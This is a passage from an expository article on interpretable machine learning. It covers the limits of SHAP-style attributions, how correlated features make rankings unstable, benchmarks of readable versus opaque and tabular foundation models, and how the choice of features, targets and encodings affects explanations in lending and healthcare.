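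The difficulty appears even in a model with one feature, such as income. Suppose an applicant has a 60% chance of approval and the average over all applicants is 50%. Any complete method must then attribute +10 percentage points to income. Two models can both produce these figures even if, near the applicant's income, the chance of approval rises with income in one and falls in the other. We can always adjust how each model treats people with much higher or lower incomes until its average is 50%. The two models then have identical attributions, although a slightly higher income would help the applicant in one and hurt them in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend this construction to models with many features.

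Suppose someone uses the attributions to judge whether a model is rising or falling. Let p be the probability of a correct verdict on the hardest rising model, and q the probability on the hardest falling one. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin (p = q = ½) reaches this limit, as does always answering "rising" (p = 1, q = 0). The result requires some of the comparison cases to lie outside the neighbourhood. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can.

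This guarantee covers the worst case, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong half the time in ordinary use. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at averages too. In one very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and found the right answers by moving individual features up and down by as much as 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. LIME and methods based on the local slope did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

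All these methods still give the right answer for a linear model, and the slope at the applicant's own position is reliable for a small enough change. In a GAM, the SHAP value for a feature is the height of that feature's curve above or below the average. An applicant can be high on a falling part of the curve, so the SHAP value alone doesn't show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the model's output. A reader can see this from the curve itself.

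Often a better way to find out whether a model responds to a feature is to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how many queries this takes when the output can't change faster than the feature does. For example, five randomly chosen changes would detect a response of at least 1 percentage point to changes of up to 5 points in one feature at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that may matter only in combination, such as ten pixels of a watermark, detecting such a response over 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is practical only for narrow questions.

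### Why rankings change when features are correlated

People often use attributions to rank features by importance. These rankings are unreliable when features are collinear, meaning so strongly correlated that one can stand in for another. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that under collinearity no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher attribution. A stable ranking stays the same when a developer retrains the model. A complete ranking orders every pair of features without ties; this sense of completeness is unrelated to whether attributions add up.

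Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces an equally good model that relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models. But a faithful ranking of the second model must put the debt ratio first, so no ranking can meet all three conditions.

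Caraker and colleagues have checked this complete proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof depends on the assumption that the two models exist. They do when there are many good models, as in a large Rashomon set, and some rely on different members of a correlated pair. If two features are exactly interchangeable, swapping their roles in any model gives an equally accurate model with the attributions reversed. A symmetrical training procedure then produces models that rank each feature first half the time.

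This happens in boosted trees because each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. If the first tree splits on income, it captures much of the information that income shares with the debt ratio, so later trees gain less from splitting on the ratio. With a different random seed, the first tree may split on the ratio instead, which has the opposite effect. In an idealised calculation with a correlation of 0.9, the feature used first receives about 5.3 times as many splits as the other. Caraker and colleagues found a ratio of about 2 in simulations with one-split trees, so the calculation is only a rough guide. The problem is smaller in random forests because they build their trees independently and the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

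According to Caraker and colleagues, the correlation between income and the debt ratio in lending data is typically 0.7 to 0.85 in absolute value. They describe a lender retraining a credit model 20 times on the same data. SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the others, so the main reason in a refusal letter could depend on a random seed. But correlation alone doesn't guarantee an even split. If income predicts default clearly better than the debt ratio, SHAP may rank income first for every good model.

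The problem appears to be common. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They consider this a lower bound, because the survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at its 10% threshold. However, a dataset counted as unstable because of one pair of features may still have many features whose order is stable.

Correlated features can also make readable models misleading. Lasso, a method that fits linear models with few features, tends to keep one of a group of correlated features and drop the rest, and retraining can change which one it keeps. Readers can see which features the model uses, but they cannot conclude that the dropped ones are unimportant.

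### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, called DASH, is to train many models with different random seeds, average each feature's attributions, and report a tie when the difference between two averages is too small to distinguish from noise. The lender can keep using its original model because only the explanation changes. Developers can also remove or merge correlated features before training.

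Averaging alone can't settle a true tie. The averages for two interchangeable features will always differ slightly, in a direction that depends on chance, so a complete ranking would still be arbitrary. If one feature really does matter more on average, additional models help to reveal it. Let Δ be the average difference between the two attributions and σ the typical variation in that difference from one model to another. To get the order right 95% of the time, the analyst needs about

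2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. A difference half as large therefore takes four times as many. In a breast cancer dataset, the least stable pair consisted of two measurements of tumour cells, perimeter and area, with Δ/σ of about 0.15. The formula gives about 120 models for that pair.

According to the paper's summary, 25 models bring the rate of reversals below 1%, but its detailed results include higher rates. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, reversals fell from 18.7% with one model to 3.7% with 25. For the perimeter and area pair, the rate with 25 models was still 29.8%. Another method, which leaves features unranked when their confidence intervals overlap, had a reversal rate of 0.2% at a correlation of 0.5, partly because it left the difficult pairs undecided and ranked only about 22 of 40.

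Averaging also shifts the explanation from the particular model that refused an applicant to what the training procedure tends to learn from the data. If that model relied heavily on the debt ratio, an average over 24 others that relied on income doesn't explain the refusal. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge the difference and advise anyone examining a specific model to report that model's own attributions, with a warning that they are unstable. The average and its ties are more useful to a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease.

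### Explanations that answer a stated question

These proofs all still allow for a short, accurate answer to a specific question about a complex model. Rao proposes that a requirement to explain a model state its purpose and then specify the relevant inputs, the acceptable error, and the explanation's permitted form and maximum length. Suzuki and Wang likewise recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

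A lender that uses a forest of 1,000 decision trees might want to tell an applicant whether the model would have approved the same application with debts of 35% of income instead of 45%. One query gives the exact answer, which the lender can report in a sentence. A regulator might ask whether raising income ever lowers the chance of approval. That question covers many more applicants, and a sample of queries could find a violation but could not by itself prove that none exists.

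The person asking also has to define the change carefully. If a query raises income but holds the debt ratio at 45%, it describes someone whose debts have grown in proportion to their pay. An applicant who expects a pay rise and no new borrowing needs a query that raises income and lowers the ratio to match.

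## Comparisons of readable and opaque models on real datasets

The mathematical results give reason to expect that readable models will often match opaque ones on noisy tabular data, but they don't establish how often. Researchers measure this in benchmark studies by training many kinds of model on the same datasets and comparing their errors on held-out cases. In many older benchmarks, the only readable models were linear models and ordinary decision trees. More recent ones include methods that search harder for an accurate readable model.

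### Three newer readable methods

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a method from Microsoft Research, as a modern type of GAM. An EBM learns a curve for each feature by boosting. The training algorithm fits a very small tree to one feature, corrects the predictions slightly, and moves on to the next feature, cycling through all the features many times. The trees for a feature such as age add up to that feature's curve. The developer can also include joint effects for a few pairs of features, and people can read each joint effect as a heat map.

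Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data. It starts with random expressions made from the features and operations such as multiplication and logarithms. It keeps the expressions that fit best, then alters and recombines them over many rounds. This produces formulas ranging from short and rough to long and accurate, and the method selects one using a scoring rule that penalises length.

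Optimal sparse trees are chosen as a whole, whereas ordinary tree training never revises an early question. The algorithm GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) minimises the tree's error plus a penalty for each leaf. It doesn't have to build every tree, because it can often calculate that no tree beginning with certain questions could beat the best one found so far.

### Readable models compared with one another

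*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested all three. It covers nine methods for regression (predicting a number) on 137 datasets and seven for yes-or-no classification on 79. Four methods can do both and are counted in each group. The researchers tuned each method separately on each dataset.

In regression, EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression, polynomial formulas and a GAM that fits its curves with neural networks came next, ahead of linear models, single trees and nearest-neighbour methods. The difference in raw scores between EBMs and symbolic regression was not statistically significant, so a short formula did about as well as a full set of curves. Symbolic regression performed relatively worse on larger datasets. Tripling its training time on ten of them made almost no difference, and its formulas stayed short however much data there was, so the researchers attribute this to the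 penalty on formula length.

In classification, EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. The other models' results overlapped too much to rank them reliably.

The researchers also asked whether they could predict a dataset's difficulty from its properties. They measured, for example, how closely the best single feature tracks the outcome, how well a straight-line model fits, and whether similar cases have similar outcomes. They trained a random forest to predict the methods' average score from these properties. Its R², the share of the variation between datasets that it could account for, was 0.64 for regression but only 0.28 for classification. They could predict which of two methods would do better for most pairs in regression but for hardly any in classification. Decisions about loans, bail and diagnosis are mostly yes-or-no tasks, so developers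 working on them generally have to try several methods.

The study uses "interpretability tax" to mean extra training time, not a loss of accuracy. Searching for optimal trees is slow, and more flexible readable models such as EBMs also took ten to a hundred times as much computation as simpler ones. But the study limited final training runs to five minutes, so the extra time would matter little to a lender that retrains its model once a month.

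These results call for some caution because the researchers measured readability by counting non-zero terms in linear models and nodes in trees. GOSDT's trees were much smaller than the ordinary algorithm's and only slightly less accurate. But a node count is the same whether the questions are about age or an obscure laboratory code. The counts also can't show whether a tree is more readable than a formula, and the researchers didn't make that comparison.

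The datasets were also tidier than many real ones. The researchers started with a public collection of 450 and removed those that were synthetic or had more than two classes. Only nine of the remaining 216 had any missing values, so little changed when the researchers deleted columns with over 30% of values missing and then any row that still had a gap. Hospital records usually have many missing values, so the rankings may not carry over to them.

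The study's biggest limitation is that it includes no opaque models. It can help a developer choose among readable methods, but it can't show what the developer would give up by using one instead of an opaque model.

### The gap between readable and opaque models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used models on 20 tabular datasets, across 68,500 model runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which means that readable models aren't always less accurate. Readable models could still have been less accurate on some of the 20 datasets, and the conclusion doesn't quantify any such loss.

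INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, adapted from a *Harvard Business Review* article, summarises a study of nearly 100 classification datasets. A readable model was as accurate as the opaque ones on almost 70% of the datasets and less accurate on the other 30 or so. The readable models were small trees, short sets of rules and simple linear models, so this is a stricter test than one that allows GAMs with dozens of curves. The article also mentions an earlier loan-default model that was just under 1% less accurate than its opaque equivalent.

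The size of the losses is clearer in Peterson, McGrath and Cavanaugh (2024), *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black Box*. They compared their own method, the sparsity-ranked lasso, with random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on 110 datasets. The method fits a linear model that may include squared features and products of two features, but it requires stronger evidence to include these than to include the original features.

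For yes-or-no outcomes, the measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The readable method averaged 0.859, random forests 0.851 and boosted trees 0.853. For numerical outcomes, the readable method's average R² was 0.68, against 0.72 for random forests. Neither difference from the forests was statistically significant, but the R² result is weak evidence of a tie because the confidence interval for the gap ran from 0.04 in the readable method's favour to 0.11 against it.

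The readable method also did much worse on some datasets than these averages suggest. It was more than 5% behind the best model on 21% of the yes-or-no datasets and 38% of the numerical ones. On one dataset about sleep apnea, its R² was 0.38, compared with 0.96 for the forest. Peterson and colleagues found that their software had by default discarded every product of two features because those products were nearly constant. When they changed that setting, the readable model reached an R² of 0.91 in cross-validation, compared with 0.76 for the forest. On a small boxing dataset, the readable method did worse than guessing until they allowed more flexible curves.

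An artificial dataset with ten yes-or-no features was a harder case. The outcome depends on whether the number of "yes" answers among five of the features is even. The readable method scored 0.50, the same as guessing, and the forest scored 0.97. No single feature or pair of features gives any information about the outcome, so a method that uses only single features and pairs can't find the pattern. Boosted trees also failed on this dataset.

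The study covers only datasets with fewer than 10,000 cases and at most 50 features, and the researchers did little tuning of the opaque models. They acknowledge that newer or better-tuned opaque models might well do better.

### The FICO credit challenge

FICO, the credit-scoring company formerly called Fair Isaac, held a competition using the records of about 10,000 loan applicants, with 23 features each. Rudin, in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, gives these results:

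| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best opaque models | 73% | 0.80 |
| Duke University's additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| IBM's six-question model | 71.8% | 0.62 |

The accuracy figure for the opaque models comes from boosted trees, and the AUC figure from a neural network. The Duke model, by Rudin's own team, combines the features into ten subscores and the subscores into a final risk. It was at least as good as the opaque models on both measures, though the lead is too small to mean much, since even a test on all 10,000 applicants would leave a margin of error of about 0.9 points on an accuracy of 73%.

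IBM's model won first prize. Its accuracy was only 1.2 percentage points below the best opaque model's, or 12 more wrong decisions per thousand, but it was far worse at ranking applicants by risk. A lender that only approves or refuses applicants might accept that, but one that sets each borrower's interest rate by risk probably could not. The size of the gap therefore depends on how the lender uses the output, and a benchmark that reports a single measure can miss this.

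### Tabular foundation models

Most of these comparisons used random forests or boosted trees as the opaque competitor. Since 2025, tabular foundation models have been a stronger one. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a vast number of tables, most of them synthetic. For example, a lender gives it past loans with their outcomes, plus a new application, and the network predicts the new outcome without further training. The best known is TabPFN. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), researchers still have a very limited understanding of how these models arrive at predictions.

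The best evidence on how EBMs compare with them comes from *TabArena*, a public leaderboard introduced by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025). They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51, rejecting duplicates, tables derived from images, datasets with outcomes generated by a formula and datasets with leaks, among others. Only 13 of the 196 datasets in one earlier benchmark met these standards. They would also have rejected the even-or-odd puzzle in the study by Peterson and colleagues.

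The leaderboard ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. A lead of 400 points means a method should win on about ten datasets for each one it loses. Elo doesn't show how large the wins are, so Erickson and colleagues also report "improvability", the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the given method's, averaged over datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, they define the error as 1 minus the AUC. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.80 on one dataset and the best method has 0.84, their errors are 0.20 and 0.16, so the EBM's improvability on that dataset is 20%.

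Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, a report on a rival foundation model, reproduce the leaderboard as of October 2026. These are some of its 99 entries:

| Method | Elo | Improvability, all datasets | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 38.7% | 32.1% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% | 15.9% | 25.0% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 16.4% | 22.1% |
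| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 16.7% | 10.2% | 19.0% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 7.6% | 2.8% | 9.2% |

All of these except TabPFN-3.5 are tuned versions that blend several models of the same type. A blend of EBMs is harder to read than a single EBM, and the tuned EBM's rating drops to 1,220 without blending.

The EBM did slightly better overall than the random forest, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction. It did slightly worse than CatBoost, which should beat the EBM on about 70% of datasets. TabPFN-3.5 should beat the EBM on about 97%. By a rough conversion of the classification figures, where an EBM has an AUC of 0.80, CatBoost would typically have about 0.81 and TabPFN-3.5 about 0.83.

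Other studies report gaps of similar size, though they compare foundation models with boosted trees rather than with readable models. *TabTune* (2025) reports a typical gain of 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores on 49 classification datasets of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for the boosted-tree method XGBoost. The confidence interval for the difference is 0.010 to 0.047.

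On average, foundation models have reopened the gap between readable and opaque models. Noise therefore can't be the only reason so many algorithms tie. If forests, boosted trees and GAMs had all reached the limit that noise sets, no new method could have done better. On at least some datasets, they must have tied because they shared the same shortcomings. Scarce data also used to favour simple models, but foundation models bring in patterns from their earlier training, and Erickson and colleagues found them strongest on small datasets. The averages don't show how much of the gain comes from very noisy tasks such as predicting loan default, where there may still be little room for improvement.

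EBMs clearly led the earlier ranking of readable models in regression, but regression is also where they are furthest behind boosted trees on this leaderboard. The leaderboard has only 13 regression datasets, so its regression result is less certain than its classification result.

The people who run and report such benchmarks often have a stake in the outcome. Two of the researchers behind TabArena helped develop an earlier version of TabPFN, and one of them is affiliated with a company that develops tabular foundation models. Still, the leaderboard's code is public, and several competing companies' models also score far above the EBM. A bigger concern is that TabArena leaves out data in which time matters. A lender, for example, always trains on past applicants and predicts for future ones. BeyondArena, a newer collection of 142 datasets, includes such data, but none of the 41 methods in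 its results is an EBM.

It may be possible to make foundation models partly readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the final layer so that every prediction is a visible weighted average of past outcomes. On 55 datasets, the modified models performed about as well as existing ones. For example, a loan officer could see that a refusal rested mainly on twelve earlier borrowers who defaulted, but not how the rest of the network determined that those borrowers were similar to the applicant.

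### Working out the gap for a single task

A lender or hospital cannot determine from a benchmark average how much predictive performance it would lose by using a readable model on its own data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and moving up through GAMs to see how much each increase in complexity improves performance. A lender or hospital can combine this approach with the check that Semenova and colleagues suggest for a large Rashomon set.

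The developer first compares the errors of different kinds of algorithms, such as a linear model, a forest, boosted trees and a tabular foundation model. Similar errors favour a readable model, while widely different errors suggest that the data contain patterns only some methods can find. The developer then fits the best sparse models available and tries to improve them.

Next, the developer compares the best readable model with the best opaque one on fresh data, which has been used neither to train the models nor to choose among them. Otherwise, part of the winner's measured lead will be luck. The fresh cases should also be ones where the decision is in doubt. Rudin warns that adding obvious cases inflates a model's apparent performance. Adding them also shrinks the measured gap between the two models. If both models get every obvious case right and such cases make up half the test, the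 measured gap is half the gap on the doubtful cases. Finally, the developer works out the consequences of the remaining errors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender has 6,000 past loans. In cross-validation, a linear model is wrong on 24.6% of them, a forest 24.3%, boosted trees 23.9% and a foundation model 23.6%, a spread of only one percentage point. A points score with six conditions is wrong on 24.4%, so the lender tests it against the foundation model on 2,000 loans from the following year.

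The score makes 494 mistakes and the foundation model 480, a gap of 14 loans or 0.7 points. To see how far chance could explain this, the lender counts the loans on which only one of the models was wrong. Suppose these are 94 for the score and 80 for the foundation model. The 95% margin of error on the gap is about

1.96 × √(94 + 80) ≈ 26 loans

so the true gap could be anywhere from 0.6 points in the score's favour to 2 points against it.

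The lender decides 5,000 applications a year and loses an average of $600 per mistake. An accuracy gap of 0.7 percentage points costs $21,000 a year, and a gap of 2 percentage points costs $60,000. If checking and explaining the opaque model would cost an extra $80,000 a year, the lender should use the points score, even on the least favourable estimate.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital wants an alarm for patients who are about to deteriorate. Its nurses can respond to alarms for one patient in ten, so the hospital compares what share of deteriorating patients each model catches within that limit. The cross-validation results vary widely, from 66% for a linear model to 75% for a forest, 80% for boosted trees and 83% for a foundation model. A GAM catches 68%, and letting two pairs of features act jointly raises that to 71%.

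The hospital then tests the improved GAM and the foundation model on 20,000 new patients, of whom 1,000 deteriorate. Each model raises 2,000 alarms. The foundation model catches 820 of the 1,000 and the GAM catches 700. Counting both false alarms and missed patients, their error rates are 6.8% and 8.0%. The gap of 1.2 points is only slightly larger than the lender's, but it includes 120 more patients whom the GAM misses. If the foundation model caught 170 patients that the GAM missed, and the GAM caught 50 that the foundation model missed, the margin of error on the difference of 120 is about 29, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

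If earlier treatment saves one in twenty of the patients caught, about six more patients in every 20,000 would die with the GAM than with the foundation model. That outweighs any savings on audits or explanations, so on these figures the hospital should use the foundation model. It could still examine the 170 patients whom only the foundation model caught. If many of them had, for example, a falling blood pressure together with a rising heart rate, the hospital could add that combination to the GAM as a feature and repeat the comparison on another set of new patients.

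## Choices about features, measurements and targets

The benchmarks took each dataset's columns as given, but a poor choice of columns can make even a very small model unreadable. The MIT lecture *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML* gives the example of a decision tree that predicts house prices in California. Anyone can follow the tree's yes-or-no questions, but they are about the output of principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original columns with a smaller number of weighted sums. A reader can check whether component 2 is below a cut-off without learning anything about houses. In Lipton's terms, this small tree is simulatable but not decomposable.

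### What people need from a feature

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) list properties that features may need, based on five projects with people who had no training in machine learning. In one, social workers used a risk score from 1 to 20 to decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. In another, six clinicians used predictions of complications after heart surgery. The other three concerned online courses, cyberattacks and satellite monitoring. Confusion about features was a major obstacle in all five. The child-welfare model was linear, and people had chosen its 400 or so features and described them in ordinary language. Users still had to work out what lines such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE" meant.

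| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Correlates with the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed |
| Model-compatible | Has a format the model accepts | A number instead of a word |
| Model-ready | Has the exact format used in training | Horsepower on a standardized scale |
| Readable | Uses words or codes the user knows | "Age", not "x12" |
| Human-worded | Uses the user's natural phrasing | "The child has no siblings" |
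| Understandable | Refers to a real quantity the user can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Has a believable connection to the outcome | Past referrals, for the risk of abuse |
| Abstract concept | Combines measurements under an expert's term | "Participation" in a course |
| Trackable | Leads back to the raw data | Average heart rate shown with the recording |
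| Simulatable | Can be recalculated by the user | "Total miles travelled per year" |

Developers and theorists mostly need the first three properties. Decision-makers and the people affected are more likely to need the next three, and ethicists may need either set. Anyone may want the last four. A feature can have some properties and lack others. For example, child-welfare screeners understood the feature "parents missing date of birth", but one screener could not imagine why it would lower a child's risk.

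Users' preferences also differ by field. *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022) reports that the clinicians wanted the original heart-rate values behind a summary, while education specialists preferred many small measurements combined into "participation". These are case reports from a team that built the tools, so they are good evidence that such problems occur but not of how common they are. Zytek and colleagues also reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features. Only 30 offered any definition, and only one measured interpretability directly in a user study.

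### What to predict

Before choosing features, a developer has to choose a target, the outcome the model will predict. Often the dataset has no column for what people care about, so the developer uses a substitute.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The programme was for patients with complex health needs, but the score predicted their medical costs. It did not use race, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues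 suggest that barriers to getting care and how the health system treats patients both contribute to this difference.

To test the effect of the target, the researchers trained new models in the same way on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients: its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. Doctors reviewed the original score before enrolling patients, but this corrected little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection at the same scores.

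A readable formula alone would not have revealed the fault. It might have contained sensible items such as diagnoses and medications, all with plausible weights, because sicker patients generally cost more. To find the fault, a reader would also have to know that the target was cost and that equally sick people incur different costs. Routine checks might have missed it too. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity tests would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

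A poor target also changes which features are useful. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* investigates this problem for the same kind of programme. If patients who live far from a clinic seek less care, adding distance to the model would improve its predictions of cost but lower the scores of distant patients who are as ill as those nearby.

### What to measure

Features can also be proxies for something else. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a study in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke. These features are not relevant to stroke, but they identify people who use a lot of health care.

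*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the best-known case of this kind, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities. But another method produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

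Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The features described the patients but not the treatment that followed, so the benefit of intensive care appeared in the model as an effect of asthma. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent these patients home.

The researchers knew several ways to correct how the neural network treated asthma, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind it had learned. They chose logistic regression instead. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with some joint effects on data from the project. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. The asthma pattern reappeared, and the curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain,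 which the original researchers had not noticed. An expert can delete or redraw such a curve without retraining the model.

The curve could not show why asthma seemed protective. To explain it, someone had to find the pattern implausible and know how hospitals treat people with asthma. A treatment effect that matched doctors' expectations could easily go unnoticed. Whether the pattern is an error also depends on the model's purpose. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under the care patients normally receive.

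From 2007, Rudin's team worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using dispatchers' notes and records of underground equipment going back to the 1880s. Rudin reports that complex methods were no more accurate than logistic regression, but power engineers could comment on the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team find problems in the dataset and redefine the task. Rudin says this improved overall accuracy but gives no figures, and no second team tried the same task with an opaque model.

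Experts and members of the public can also help create features before training. The MIT lecture describes two systems that let them do so. Flock shows people two examples, such as a painting by Monet and one by Sisley, and asks them to say which is which and why. It splits their answers into phrases, groups similar phrases, and asks people to turn each group into a question, such as whether the painting has flowers in it. The answers to these questions become features. According to the lecture, these features produced better results than raw data, machine-made features or human classification alone. In Ballet, contributors who can program each write a short piece of code that computes a feature, and the system evaluates it and adds it to a shared collection.

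### How to encode it

Developers usually transform measurements before training, and the form they choose can make the same payment history very easy or very hard to discuss. Suppose a lender has data on how many days late each applicant paid in each of the past 12 months. In every month, the average is 4 days and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 10 days. One applicant paid 34 days late two months ago, 44 days late three months ago, and on time in the other ten months.

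The developer standardizes each value by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The two late payments become 3.0 and 4.0, and each payment on time becomes −0.4. PCA then combines the 12 values into two components, with weights simplified here:

A = 0.29 × (sum of all 12 values) = 0.87

B = 0.29 × (sum for the latest six months − sum for the six before) = 2.26

An application is refused if 0.6A + 0.4B is above 1, and this applicant scores 1.43. Although the formula has just two terms, the loan officer can say only that component B was too high.

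In this case the developer can reverse the transformations exactly. Multiplying out the formula shows that each day of lateness adds 0.029 to the score if it was in the latest six months and 0.0058 if it was earlier. The officer can then say that recent lateness counts five times as much as older lateness. This loses no accuracy because the model is unchanged. However, real PCA weights are rarely so simple, and a tree that splits on several components would turn into a series of long sums.

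The developer could instead train a new model on "missed payments in the past year", counting any payment more than 30 days late, and refuse applicants with two or more. The officer could then tell the applicant, "You missed two payments, and our limit is one. The older one will drop out of the count in nine months." This explanation is much more useful. However, the count treats a payment 31 days late the same as one 90 days late, and someone who paid 29 days late every month has no missed payments.

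The lost detail reduces accuracy only if it would have changed decisions. Suppose 10,000 applicants have one missed payment, and 2,000 of them missed it in the past three months. The new rule approves them all. If 45% of the 2,000 default, approving them is still the better guess, so knowing the timing would not help. If 55% default, a model that used the timing would refuse them and make 900 mistakes instead of 1,100, so using only the count would lower accuracy across the 10,000 by 2 percentage points. The lender could avoid this loss by adding another readable feature, "missed a payment in the past three months".

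Many models can't use a category such as contract type directly, so developers create a separate yes-or-no column for each type, which is called one-hot encoding. A pilot study in *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) found that this can fragment an explanation. One explanation gave a phone customer's two-year contract as a reason to predict that the customer would stay, and the fact that the contract was not monthly as a reason against that prediction. Another explanation in the study cited a "tenure of 6487.79", which would be more than 540 years if the unit were months.

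Grouping a numeric feature's values into ranges can also change which features appear important. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that grouping ages into ranges in an income dataset moved age by as many as 20 places in SHAP's ranking. Zytek and colleagues recommend ranges that mean something to users, such as infant, toddler and teenager, rather than ranges of equal width.

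Software can use one data format for the model and another for its readers. *Pyreal* (2023) describes a tool that converts explanations from the model's format into familiar terms. In the MIT lecture's example, it combines one-hot columns into a single category, shows income in ordinary units and replaces latitude and longitude with a city. Converting units is exact, but replacing coordinates with a city can hide differences in how the model treats neighbourhoods. Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could abuse this kind of grouping, for example by hiding the effect of race under "socioeconomic factors".

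### Which correlated features to keep

Retraining can change the ranking of strongly correlated features, as the proof about collinearity showed. Correlated features can also make a single model hard to read, even if nobody retrains it. Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. For one high-risk patient, the four largest contributions came from overlapping counts:

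| Admissions | Number | Contribution to risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Ever | 40 | 0.314 |
| Past 12 months | 19 | 0.302 |
| Past 6 months | 10 | 0.278 |
| Past 3 months | 4 | 0.214 |

All four counts include every admission in the past three months, so a doctor who looks only at the last row will underestimate how much recent admissions matter. Together the four contributions add 1.11 to the score, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about three.

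One remedy is to use periods that don't overlap. This patient had 4 admissions in the past three months, 6 in the three months before that, 9 in the preceding six months and 21 earlier. These numbers contain the same information as the overlapping counts, but each admission is counted only once. Another remedy is to add related counts together. Zytek and colleagues suggest a single total for referrals about physical, sexual and emotional abuse, because screeners had too many items to read. A total shortens the list but assumes that the different kinds of referral can share one weight or curve. The developer can also keep one of several correlated features, preferably one that users understand, and check how accuracy changes.

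### How to treat missing values

Hospitals often don't record a measurement when a patient seems well. In the pneumonia data, a zero could mean that nobody had taken the measurement or that staff assumed it was normal. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, and there were no recorded values between 40 and 120. The GAM's curve still crossed that range, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the model had learned from patient data that all such heart rates carried the same risk. If another hospital entered every patient's actual heart rate, the model would use this unsupported part of the curve for most of them.

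A missing test result can be informative. The pneumonia model predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen, a measurement related to kidney function, probably because doctors had not ordered the test for people who looked healthy. That pattern could disappear if the hospital began testing everyone.

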